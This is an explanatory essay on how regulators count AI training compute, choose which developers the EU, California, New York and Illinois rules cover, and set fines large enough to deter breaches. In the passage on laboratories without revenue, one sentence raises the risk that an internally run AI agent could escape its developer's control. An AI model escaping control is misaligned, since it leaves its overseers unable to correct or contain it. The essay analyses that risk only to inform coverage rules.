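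A developer can miscalculate its training compute if it overlooks the format in which its chips store numbers. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's peak speed, so a developer that trains in 8-bit format but uses the 16-bit speed in its calculation will report about half the true figure. The European Commission's guidelines give operations equal weight whatever their precision. A log of chip activity can overstate the figure because it records everything the chips did, which may include other jobs on the same hardware or repeat calculations of intermediate results. Chips repeat these calculations to save memory, and the guidelines leave them out.

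Erben and colleagues prefer the chip method for regulation because it is simple, works for any training technique and does not require the developer to disclose its design or data. However, it cannot distinguish between techniques run on the same chips, which becomes a problem if the law counts only some kinds of computation.

They also suggest using both methods and taking the harmonic mean, a kind of average that gives more weight to the lower number. If one method gives 7 × 10^24 and the other 1.4 × 10^25, the ordinary average is 1.05 × 10^25 and the harmonic mean is 9.3 × 10^24. For a model this close to the threshold, the choice of average would determine whether the presumption of systemic risk applies.

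The European Commission lets the provider choose its method for estimating training compute. The estimate must be accurate, in the provider's best judgement, to within 30 per cent of the reported figure, and the provider must document its assumptions. A run reported at 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have just reached the 10^25 threshold, and a run reported at 1.4 × 10^25 could have fallen short of it.

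An authority will find it hard to enforce a 30 per cent margin. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold between a provider's two estimates as evidence of non-compliance. A developer that reported half its true compute would exceed the margin, but the authority could not prove it from the estimates alone, because honest estimates sometimes differ by a factor of two.

### What the count includes

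The European Commission's general rule is that providers should count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, particularly any that directly updates its weights. The table shows how the guidelines apply this rule.

| Computation | Counted? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that update the model's weights | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
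| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training other models whose weights the developer merges into this one or uses as its starting point | Yes |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | No |
| Training a reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments that only teach the staff something | No |
| Evaluations and safety tests | No |

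Fine-tuning often adds almost nothing to total training compute. Erben and colleagues calculate that one preference-training stage of Tülu 405B, a model built on Llama, took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, while the original training took 4 × 10^25. Reinforcement learning for reasoning can use much more, and it made up a significant part of the compute used by the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

Synthetic data, which is training material written by a model, can also change the result. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, but must count the compute used to generate all 100. Suppose a model with 400 billion parameters writes 10 trillion tokens and the developer keeps 1 trillion. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so the developer must add 8 × 10^24 FLOP, or 80% of the European threshold. If the guidelines counted only the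 tokens it kept, the developer would add a tenth as much.

Erben and colleagues would have left the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data out of the count, because an auditor often cannot tell whether a model wrote a given text, let alone which model, and because a developer that buys its data should not get a lower count than one that makes its own. These are good objections, but the Act's preamble includes synthetic data generation in cumulative compute, so the Commission had little room to exclude it altogether.

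The guidelines are more lenient about distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one. They exclude the large model's training compute, and so adopt neither of the remedies that Pistillo and Villalobos proposed. They are stricter about combining models. If a developer builds one model from the weights of ten others, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, the guidelines add up the training compute of all ten. Erben and colleagues would have counted only the largest, though they acknowledge that this could allow a developer to hide compute.

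The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with its large pre-training run, and treats any later training by the same provider, or on the provider's behalf, as part of the same model. A model can therefore cross the training-compute threshold after its release.

### When the developer must notify

The two-week deadline for notifying the European Commission can start before a model crosses the threshold, as the Commission's *General FAQ* confirms. The 20,000 chips in the example reach 10^25 FLOP after about two weeks. If the deadline started only then, the run could double in size before the Commission heard of it.

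The European Commission expects providers to estimate their training compute before pre-training starts. A provider whose estimate is above the threshold must notify the Commission, giving the figure to two significant digits and describing how it made the estimate. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep tracking its total compute throughout the model's life.

Erben and colleagues compare several points at which a developer could notify the authority of a training run. A developer starts planning its infrastructure three to twelve months before training, when its compute estimates are still very uncertain. They recommend notification when the developer commits its chips to the run, between a few days and two weeks before the start. By then the estimate is reliable and the developer has spent little of the money, but the authority has hardly any time to prepare. A developer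 that keeps updating one model indefinitely never reaches such a point, so they suggest that it notify the authority when it commits to a programme of training that it expects to cross the threshold.

### Modifying another company's model

The European Commission treats a company that fine-tunes someone else's model as the provider of the modified model, with duties of its own, if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For an original trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the original is a model with systemic risk, the new provider takes on the heavier duties for such models and must notify the Commission. The Commission describes this as an exceptional case and limits the required documentation to the modification.

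Few modifications use close to a third of the compute that went into pre-training. Apart from a small robotics model, the largest case of fine-tuning Heim and Koessler knew of used about 14 per cent.

If the company does not know how much compute the original used and cannot estimate it, the guidelines replace the limit with a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. Oddly, this means that a company that uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to modify the model above becomes a provider if the original developer keeps its compute figure secret, but not if the developer publishes it.

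The rule is also a weak indicator of danger. Erben and colleagues point out that post-training with very little compute can greatly improve particular capabilities relevant to systemic risk. The one-third threshold is a reasonable guide to when a model has become a different product, but an authority worried about a specific skill would have to test for it.

### How an authority can learn of a run

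A developer might understate the compute used in a training run, or not report the run at all. An authority that checks only the reports it receives will miss unreported runs.

| Source | What it reveals | Cost in confidentiality | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own report | The count, the method and the assumptions | High if it includes the model's design and data, lower for chip records | Consistent falsehoods and undeclared runs |
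| Cloud providers | Who rented how many chips, and for how long | The authority learns about customers' plans, but need not see the model or data | Developers' own data centres and work spread over several providers |
| Data-centre and chip records | Who has enough chips for a large run | Low for public announcements, high for sales records and surveillance | What the chips are doing |
| Outside estimates | The rough size of a run, without the developer's help | Little or none | Small differences near a threshold and unusually efficient training |
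| Whistleblowers | False records and hidden runs | Reports may contain trade secrets and put the employee at risk | Anything no employee notices or is willing to report |

The developer's report is the easiest place to start, because the AI Act already requires providers to document their training compute, training time and energy use. Erben and colleagues propose that the authority compare the two counts with each other and with a third estimate based on electricity. If each of the 20,000 chips drew one kilowatt, including its share of the cooling, a 145-day run would use about 70 gigawatt-hours. A developer that reported a tenth of its true compute would have to explain why it used so much electricity. But the developer supplies all of these numbers, so the check catches careless reports more reliably than fraudulent ones.

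Cloud providers can supply independent evidence of a training run's size because they already record, for billing, how many chips each customer uses and how the chips are connected. Renting tens of thousands of chips on a fast network for several weeks suggests a large training run, and multiplying the chips' combined peak speed by the rental time gives an upper limit on its size. An authority could also require cloud providers to verify the identity and owners of their largest customers, as banks do to prevent money laundering.

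This evidence is weaker when the developer and the cloud provider belong to the same group, since the company is then vouching for itself. About three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need help from other governments or would have to enforce its law abroad. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary version, in which the developer asks its cloud provider for records that support its report. This benefits honest developers but does not check dishonest ones, who will not ask for the records.

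An authority can use records of chips and data centres to decide where to look for undeclared runs. Companies often announce large purchases, as Meta did when it acquired 350,000 H100s. The authority could also make chip sellers report large sales, or look for unknown sites with satellite images and data on electricity use. Erben and colleagues would keep that kind of surveillance as a last resort against companies suspected of persistent fraud.

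Outsiders can also estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. This method assumes the model was trained with typical efficiency, so it would have given a wrong estimate for a model like GPT-5.

For the closed models of 2026, estimates based on hardware are likely to be wide but still useful. If an analyst knows only that a developer used 100,000 H100s, and assumes a run of two to four months at 20 to 60 per cent utilisation, the total lies between about 1.0 × 10^26 and 6.2 × 10^26 FLOP. This whole sixfold range is above both the European and the Californian thresholds. Outsiders can therefore identify the very largest runs with some confidence. Their estimates are much less reliable for a model near a threshold, where an error of a factor of two can put it on the wrong side.

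Employees may know things that no external record shows, such as whether someone has altered a log. The AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report infringements, protecting them from retaliation. Erben and colleagues consider it an open question whether that protection is enough for staff at AI companies.

### Checking through the chips

All these sources depend on someone's honesty or on indirect evidence. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed having the chips themselves keep the record. In the summary by Erben and colleagues, the chips log their activity, regulators inspect the logs regularly, and authorities track chips through the supply chain. The tracking is needed because a developer could otherwise train on chips that no inspector knew about, and the logs are needed because counting the chips would not show what they had done.

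Such a system could in principle detect both false reports and undeclared runs. Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the necessary technology did not yet exist and that full use would require governments, chipmakers, cloud companies and developers to cooperate worldwide. A regulator that has to enforce a threshold now therefore needs other methods.

Later work divides verification into parts. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) has the owners and users of large computing clusters declare what they own and how they use it. To establish that all large uses comply with the rules, inspectors then check the declared uses and, separately, check that no large uses are missing from the declarations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists three separate goals: finding the chips, showing that known chips are not performing a large training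 run, and confirming that the results of model evaluations are authentic.

Both works are about agreements between countries, where one government may have no legal power over another's companies. A domestic regulator can demand documents and punish false answers, so it can accept weaker technical proof than a treaty partner would.

### The American reporting duty

The United States had a reporting duty before the EU's took effect. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. According to Heim and Koessler, it required companies to tell the government about current or planned work on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Companies also had to report how they protected the weights and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

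A second test applied to hardware and required companies to report the existence and location of any computing cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations a second, whatever they used it for. A third provision called for American cloud companies to identify foreign customers who trained highly capable models on their machines and to report the training to the Secretary of Commerce.

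The cluster test set a high threshold of 10^20 operations a second. The cluster of 100,000 H100s that xAI brought into operation at Memphis in July 2024 was the first installation of that size. At the H100's 16-bit peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second, those chips together reach 9.9 × 10^19, just below the threshold. With 8-bit numbers they would be well above it. At 40 per cent utilisation, a cluster exactly at the threshold could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 29 days.

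Smaller clusters could complete the same run more slowly. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, about a sixth of the capacity in the cluster test. At 40 per cent utilisation, those chips would need about 179 days to reach 10^26 operations. The government would have had to rely on the developer's report about the model, because a cluster that size did not have to be reported.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required companies to report quarterly on such models and clusters. It had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, ending a reporting duty that had lasted less than fifteen months. Grok-3, the earliest model on Epoch AI's list with estimated training compute above 10^26 operations, came out in February 2025. The order also covered planned runs, so the government may have learned of some large ones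 before the duty ended.

### Runs spread over several sites or companies

A developer may split one run across several data centres, perhaps because no single site has enough chips or electricity. A rule that measures each site separately will then understate the size of the run. The order's cluster test had this weakness because it covered machines in a single data centre. Its threshold for models, however, did not depend on where the training took place.

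The European Commission counts training computation per model. A provider adds up the computation from every group of chips and every period of training, including work that contractors did on its behalf. An authority also has to combine cloud companies' reports by customer, because each company sees only its own part of a run. To recognise related companies, the authority needs to know who owns each customer.

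Training compute is harder to add up when independent companies train the same model one after another. Erben and colleagues would require notification once the original training and the later enhancement will together exceed the threshold. The Commission instead asks whether the later company used more than a third of the original training compute. Its rule is easier for a small company to apply, but it can leave out a model whose combined training compute is above the threshold, which the Commission would then have to designate individually.

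## Using company revenue or spending to decide who is covered

A legislature can avoid much of the work of counting training compute by basing coverage on the size of the company. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue for this approach, which they call entity-based regulation. A company that spends more than a set amount on AI would have duties covering its work as a whole, however much compute it used to train any one model. They repeat Ball's earlier criticism of compute thresholds, from *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, but much of their case concerns risks that even a perfect count of training compute would not capture.

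### The case for regulating the company

Some of these risks come from a developer's conduct rather than from a model. A developer might guard a valuable training method so poorly that a foreign government steals it and builds powerful models of its own. It might also hire someone who sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the internal checks that should prevent such sabotage.

Other risks depend on how a developer combines its models. In one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples, a company's strongest model is a capable autonomous agent that lacks dangerous biological data, while a much weaker model has it. Together, the two could be more dangerous than either alone. A system of several hundred small models working in parallel might also be dangerous, even though each took little compute to train.

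Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, which American law regulates largely as companies, and contrast them with drug makers, whose products need individual approval. A drug that has left the factory rarely becomes riskier because of its maker's later actions, but a failure inside a bank can make a safe product dangerous overnight. The comparison with banks suits a model that runs on the developer's own computers and changes every few weeks. It suits open-weight models less well, because the developer can't change or withdraw copies that others have downloaded, which puts it in a position closer to a drug maker's.

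Rules for individual models also need a definition of a new model, which is hard to write when developers constantly fine-tune, combine and update existing ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead require a covered company to report regularly on major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any of its models. It might also have to report any decision likely to add substantial capability or risk. The company could then decide for itself what counts as a new model.

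Their sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They count five to ten American companies at the frontier. They expect such a threshold to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because companies change more slowly than models. That may be optimistic, since a developer whose spending doubled every year would go from $125 million to $1 billion in three years, perhaps without ever catching up with the leaders.

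A proposal in Lawfare would subject all frontier developers to the rules of a self-regulatory organisation. The rules would have the force of law, and a developer could appeal to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. The organisation would still need a way to decide who counts as a frontier developer.

### The coverage rules

California and New York both start with developers of models trained on more than 10^26 FLOP, then use revenue to decide which of them owe the heavier duties. California's revenue test includes the revenue of affiliates (DLA Piper, 2025). Most of the obligations in California's SB 53 apply only to developers that meet this test, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*.

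New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025 with a spending test, using definitions that relied on the cost of computing, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated a change to a revenue test to align the law with California's, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that she signed the amendment on 27 March 2026 and that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

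In late October 2026, two New York legislators proposed returning to a spending test. StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes their bill as covering companies that develop frontier models and have spent more than $1 billion on them over three years. Baker Botts reports that Anthropic's policy framework, which preceded its draft federal bill, uses both revenue and spending.

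| Rule | Model test | Company test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP | Heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates | In force |
| RAISE Act as first passed | More than 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in compute, or a distilled model costing more than $5 million in compute | More than $100 million in total compute costs for training frontier models | Amended before taking effect |
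| RAISE Act as amended | More than 10^26 FLOP | Heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates | In force from January 2027 |
| RAISE Act 2.0 | A frontier model | More than $1 billion spent on model development over three years | Proposed |
| Anthropic's framework | A very large model | More than $500 million a year in AI revenue, or $1 billion a year in AI research spending | Proposed |
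| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample | None | More than $1 billion in AI research and development last year, or planned for this year | Proposed |

Illinois's SB 315 is the third state law on frontier AI. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Laws with similar duties can still cover different developers, so a developer has to check Illinois's definitions separately.

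New York's amendment also changed which models count as frontier models. The original act's $100 million cost test would have excluded some models above the compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP, because $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP at Heim and Koessler's 2024 price of $70 million for 10^26. It would have excluded more of them as computing became cheaper. The original act could also treat a fairly small model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model, because its cost threshold for distilled models was $5 million, which buys only about 7 × 10^24 FLOP. The amended definition, in the text published by the New York State Senate, has no distillation rule.

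The amended act still places some duties on every frontier developer. When developers release a new frontier model, they must publish basic facts such as its intended uses. They must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and they may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. Only large frontier developers must publish and follow a risk framework and send the state regular summaries of the risks of using their models internally. The act's civil penalties apply only to large developers, even for breaking the duties that all frontier developers share.

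### Four invented companies

The examples below show the differences, assuming each company does some of its development in both California and New York.

| Company | Largest model | Revenue last year | AI spending last year | AI spending over three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large laboratory | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | $10 billion | $6 billion | $12 billion |
| Laboratory without revenue | 2 × 10^26 FLOP, used only internally | None | $1.2 billion | $2 billion |
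| Open-weight publisher | 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP | $80 million | $250 million | $600 million |
| Fine-tuner | The publisher's model, plus 10^24 FLOP of further training | $40 billion | $400 million | $1.2 billion |

The next table shows which duties each company would have. "Full" means all the duties the rule places on the largest developers, and "light" means only the duties that apply to every frontier developer.

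| Rule | Large laboratory | Laboratory without revenue | Open-weight publisher | Fine-tuner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Full | Light | Light | None |
| RAISE Act as first passed | Full | Full | Full | None |
| RAISE Act as amended | Full | Light | Light | None |
| RAISE Act 2.0 | Full | Full | No new duties | Probably none |
| Anthropic's framework | Full | Full | None | None |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample | Full | Full | None | None |

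The original RAISE Act applies more broadly than any other rule here. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says the amendment narrowed the group of large developers. In this example, the amendment moves two of the four companies from full to light duties.

A revenue test misses a company that has no revenue but internally runs a model as large as many commercial ones. Such a model can be dangerous before the company sells anything, because an agent could escape or an employee could steal the weights. According to StateScoop, the wider definition in RAISE Act 2.0 is meant to cover well-funded companies without public products.

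Even after a company starts selling, the revenue test lags because it uses the previous calendar year's revenue. If the company earned $100 million in 2027 and $2 billion in 2028, its heavier duties would begin only in 2029. A spending test would have covered it earlier, and Ball and Ramakrishnan's version, which counts planned spending, could apply before the company spent the money.

The amended RAISE Act applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. A laboratory that built its model in another state and never released it could therefore avoid the act, however much it spent.

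The open-weight publisher's revenue is a poor measure of its model's reach, since anyone can download the weights without paying. The original RAISE Act only just covers the company, because its largest model cost about $105 million to train at the 2024 price of computing. If computing had been 5 per cent cheaper, the cost would have fallen just below the $100 million threshold. The European threshold has no revenue test and would give the publisher the full duties of a provider with systemic risk, unless it rebutted the presumption. That protects the public better, but it is a heavy burden for a company with $80 million in revenue.

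Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers under New York's act. Fine-tuning is a harder case, because the act counts both the original training run and later modifications towards a model's total. This could be read as adding the publisher's 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP to the fine-tuner's own compute. But the act defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used", and the fine-tuner has used only 1 per cent of the threshold.

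RAISE Act 2.0 might cover the fine-tuner, which has spent more than $1 billion over three years, but only if adapting someone else's frontier model counts as developing one. The European rule would not cover it, because its modification used far less than a third of the original training compute.

Exempting the fine-tuner makes sense if the original developer has already examined the model. In this example the original developer may not have done so, because it owes only light duties under the amended RAISE Act. A company with $40 billion in revenue could then remove the model's safeguards, and no one would owe the heavier duties for that model.

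### Shifting money between companies

A developer might try to stay below a financial threshold by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Suppose a group spends $1.2 billion a year on AI research through three subsidiaries, each spending $400 million. No subsidiary reaches the $1 billion threshold in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text, which doesn't mention affiliates. Ball and Ramakrishnan would rely on doctrines that already let courts and agencies look through corporate structures, such as veil piercing in company law and tests of common control in banking. They also expect such attempts to be obvious in an industry with so few leading firms.

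It seems simpler to put the rule for combining companies' revenue in the definition, as California and New York did. New York adds together the revenue of all companies under common control, and its definition of a "person" includes a group acting in concert. The rule does not count the revenue of investors without control, so a laboratory with no revenue of its own would still count as having none if a technology company owned 30 per cent of it but did not control it.

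Counting all revenue can also cover the wrong companies. A supermarket chain with $10 billion in sales would become a large frontier developer if a subsidiary trained one model above the compute threshold. Anthropic's framework avoids this by counting only revenue from AI, but a company that sells AI as part of a larger product would then have to decide how much of the price to attribute to the AI.

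Spending tests need their own accounting rules because developers obtain computing in different ways. One may rent chips at the market price, another may own chips and record electricity and depreciation, and a third may receive computing from an investor in exchange for shares. The federal Kill Switch bill values compute at US cloud prices, which would treat all three alike, but there is no such standard price for researchers' salaries.

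### Duties that reach harmless work

A duty that covers the whole company may apply to work that endangers nobody. If the large laboratory had to assess every model it stored, its safety staff would spend time on translation tools and abandoned prototypes. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave the choice of duties open, from simple disclosure to constant inspection like that of nuclear plants, but they want the regime to focus on severe and unfamiliar risks. They also think regulating the uses of AI would burden far more people. They argue that HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill, might have required a small business advertising a job on social media to do an impact assessment.

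New York limits this problem by applying most of a large developer's duties only to its frontier models. The required framework covers some of Ball and Ramakrishnan's concerns, such as internal governance, internal use and the security of unreleased weights. But it does not expressly mention the theft of training methods, and it does not cover a capable model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, even if the largest company develops it.

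RAISE Act 2.0 would require covered developers to report each quarter on how much of their AI research they have automated. According to PYMNTS, they would also need annual outside safety audits. Automated research can speed up the development of later models, including efficient ones that never reach a compute threshold.

### What combined tests solve and leave

A rule that covers a developer only if both its model and the company are large exempts small firms. *RTFB the RAISE Act* responded to warnings about 9,000 start-ups by saying that none of them would have had to do anything under the first version of the bill. Combining the tests also means the regulator doesn't have to examine large companies that only buy AI services.

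A rule that accepts either revenue or spending as proof of size, as Anthropic's framework does, can cover the laboratory without revenue but not the open-weight publisher, whose revenue and spending are both too low. If the rule also requires a large model, it has the weaknesses of a compute threshold. For example, if the laboratory without revenue found a more efficient method and needed only 8 × 10^25 FLOP, no rule in the table except Ball and Ramakrishnan's would cover it.

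A legislature could use separate triggers for separate duties. It could require any company with high spending to protect its secrets and report on its internal research, and require an evaluation of any large or dangerous model, whoever built it. Ball and Ramakrishnan allow for mixed triggers, and consider a model-based trigger combined with company-wide duties a sensible intermediate step.

The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to define frontier models by their dangerous capabilities rather than by fixed numbers. It worries that legal definitions of these models will diverge. A capability-based definition could cover open-weight publishers and fine-tuners. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that dangerous properties may emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure, and that developers would have a reason not to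 look for them if finding one triggered regulation.

They concede that their approach could leave out too much if dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier. A second regime might work if only a manageable number of companies built such models, but they do not expect the number to stay manageable. They admit they have no very good answer for the risks that remain, and suggest investing heavily in infrastructure that can withstand attacks using AI.

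## Setting the size of a fine

A covered developer still has to find that obeying the law costs less than breaking it. The economist Gary Becker (1968) set out this comparison in his article *Crime and Punishment*. Someone considering an offence weighs the gain against the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. For a developer that cares only about the average outcome, a fine deters a breach when

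chance of paying × fine > gain from the breach

Suppose a developer saves $50 million by skipping a required safeguard, and the authority catches one such breach in four. To make the breach unprofitable on average, the fine must exceed $50 million ÷ 0.25, or $200 million. A fine of $50 million would have an expected cost of only $12.5 million, because the developer would pay it only one time in four.

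The chance that a developer pays depends on every step the authority has to get right. If the authority notices half of all breaches and can prove half of those, the chance is one in four. At one in two, the necessary fine falls to $100 million, and at one in ten it rises to $500 million. Delay also raises the necessary fine. If the chance is one in four and the developer pays four years after the breach, earning 10 per cent a year on the money in the meantime, the fine has to be about $293 million.

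An authority may also be able to order disgorgement, which makes the developer give up the profit from the breach. The developer then loses the $50 million if the authority catches it, so the additional fine need only exceed $150 million.

In Becker's model, a high fine that is rarely imposed can deter as well as a low fine that is often imposed, and the high fine saves the state money on inspectors. Taken literally, this implies enormous fines and very little checking. But a wrongly accused company would then suffer badly, and some companies could not pay. If minor and serious breaches both carry the maximum fine, a company that has already broken one rule also has little reason not to break others.

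American states are also trying to raise the chance that a developer who breaks the law is fined. New York's attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. If such measures raised the chance from one in four to one in two, a fine half the size would deter just as well.

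### Following the harm or the gain

The formula gives the smallest fine that stops a breach. A legislature could instead base the fine on the expected harm from the breach. In the earlier example, a $20 million safeguard saved outsiders an expected $45 million, and the developer gained a net $15 million by going without it. If one breach in four is caught, a fine based on gain must exceed $60 million, while a fine based on expected harm would be $180 million.

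Both fines would deter this breach, but their effects differ when the rule requires a safeguard that costs more than the loss it prevents. Suppose the same safeguard cost $65 million and removed a total expected loss of $50 million, of which the developer would bear $5 million. Going without it would save the developer a net $60 million before any fine. A harm-based fine of $180 million has an expected cost of $45 million, so the developer would go without the safeguard and pay the fine when caught. A gain-based fine of more than $240 million has an expected cost of more than $60 million, so the developer would buy the safeguard, at a net loss to society of $15 million.

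Polinsky and Shavell (1994), in *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim or the Gain to the Injurer?*, also argue that underestimates are more likely to undermine deterrence when a fine is based on gain than when it is based on harm. If the authority in the first example estimates the gain at $12 million instead of $15 million, a fine based on that estimate is $48 million. Its expected cost is $12 million, which is less than the actual gain, so the developer skips the safeguard. If the authority bases the fine on harm and underestimates the harm by the same 20 per cent, the fine is $144 million. Its expected cost is $36 million, still well above the $15 million gain.

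The fine should be based on harm where a breach might sometimes be reasonable and someone can estimate the danger. The developer's gain is a better basis for conduct with no redeeming value, such as lying to a regulator or hiding an incident. Nobody can put a figure on the harm from one false report, and an excessive fine for lying wouldn't deter anything useful. The developer's budgets and release plans may show what it stood to gain from the lie. The penalties below all punish breaches; fines that apply only after an actual loss raise separate problems of proof.

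### What the laws allow

The text of Article 101 published by the European Commission caps European fines at a share of the provider's turnover in the preceding financial year. The three American state laws use fixed sums, and all three began or ended close to the same figure.

The maximum fine in California's SB 53 was $10 million until late amendments cut it to $1 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection writes in *SB 53* (2025) that the legislature narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", and describes the result as a "very light-touch approach". The same amendments removed a requirement for independent audits and limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that had caused actual harm.

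New York also reduced the fines in its RAISE Act. The first version allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and the amended version allows $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Governor Hochul reportedly wanted a flat $1 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The sponsors' press release, New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), presented the $3 million as an advance on California, while New York Law Journal (2025) called the stakes "modest".

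Illinois copied New York's fine amounts, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* confirms. The proposed RAISE Act 2.0 would keep those amounts but impose them per day.

The table applies each ceiling to a company with a turnover of $20 billion.

| Law | Maximum fine | For the $20 billion company | Share of a year's turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $600 million | 3% |
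| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million | 0.005% |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million, then $3 million | 0.005%, then 0.015% |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million, then $3 million | 0.005%, then 0.015% |
| RAISE Act 2.0 (proposed) | $1 million a day for a first violation, $3 million a day for later ones | $30 million over 30 days, or $90 million for a repeat | 0.15%, or 0.45% for a repeat |

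A company with $20 billion in turnover takes in $1 million, California's maximum fine, about every 26 minutes. At a one-in-four chance of paying, that fine has an expected cost of $250,000, so by itself it deters only breaches that save less than $250,000. The $10 million fine in the earlier version of SB 53 would also have been far too small to deter a developer from skipping a $50 million safeguard. Europe's $600 million fine would deter that breach if the developer saw at least a one-in-twelve chance of paying it in full. At a one-in-four chance, the fine would need to be $200 million, which a repeat offender under RAISE Act 2.0 would reach after about 67 days.

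These comparisons are a little unfair to the state laws, which mostly require developers to publish documents and report incidents. A developer saves little by not publishing a document, so a $1 million fine may be enough to deter that. But all three laws also penalise a developer for not complying with its own safety framework, and skipping a safeguard could save the developer its full cost.

### Fixed sum or percentage

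Fixed sums are simple, and a company can tell in advance the most it could owe for one violation. But legislators forget to update them. According to the New York State Senate's *Myrie bill increasing corporate penalties signed law*, the state left its maximum criminal fines for corporations unchanged from 1965 until it raised the limit for a felony from $10,000 to $80,000. A sum fixed for AI developers could become outdated much faster, since their revenue can double in a year.

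The same New York reform allows fines of up to three times a company's financial gain, so the maximum fine rises with the gain. A company that gains $50 million from a breach can be fined up to $150 million, but a fine of that size deters only if the authority catches more than one breach in three.

A ceiling set as a percentage of turnover rises with the company's size, although turnover is a rough measure of what the company gains from a breach. The supermarket chain in the earlier example, with $10 billion in sales, would face a European ceiling of 3 per cent, or $300 million. The laboratory in the earlier example spends $1.2 billion a year but has no revenue, so only the €15 million minimum ceiling would apply. If the ceiling were 3 per cent of spending instead, it would be $36 million for that laboratory.

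The maximum fine is €15 million for any provider with a turnover below €500 million. For the open-weight publisher, that is around a fifth of its $80 million annual revenue. Article 101 requires fines to be proportionate, so the Commission would have to justify fining such a small company anything near the maximum.

### Per violation or per day

A daily fine suits a continuing breach, because the developer's gain also grows with time. If a safeguard costs $50 million a year to run, the developer saves about $137,000 for each day without it. A fine of $1 million a day deters the breach if the chance of having to pay is above about 14 per cent. If the fine runs only from the day the authority sends a notice, the developer keeps everything it saved before then.

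A daily charge also gives a company found in violation a reason to fix the problem quickly. After a single fixed fine, the company faces no further penalty for waiting unless the authority brings a second case. The European Commission's text of Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments when it lists what to consider in setting an amount, but it gives no daily rate.

New York already fines companies by the day under another law. Operators of AI companions, which are chatbots designed to act as friends or partners, can owe up to $15,000 a day under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1703*. The RAISE Act also has a daily penalty, separate from the attorney general's. A large developer that fails to file a disclosure statement about its ownership and contacts, or does not correct a false one, can owe $1,000 a day under New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure*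 (2026). Illinois has the same charge. A year of this penalty comes to $365,000, which is enough to prompt a company that forgot to file but not to persuade one that has a reason to hide its owners.

Daily fines fit some breaches badly. A developer that omits a safety test before release commits the breach on one day, but the untested model may stay on sale for a year. The statute has to state whether this counts as one day of violation or 365, because under RAISE Act 2.0 the fine for a first violation would be $1 million in the first case and $365 million in the second.

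### Counting violations

Under a cap per violation, the maximum fine depends on what counts as a violation. Suppose a developer releases five models without compliant reports. If each missing report is a violation, the maximum in California is $5 million. In New York it would be $13 million if the second to fifth violations count as "subsequent". But the clause, in New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026), does not define "subsequent", and a court might reserve the higher sum for a developer that has already lost one case.

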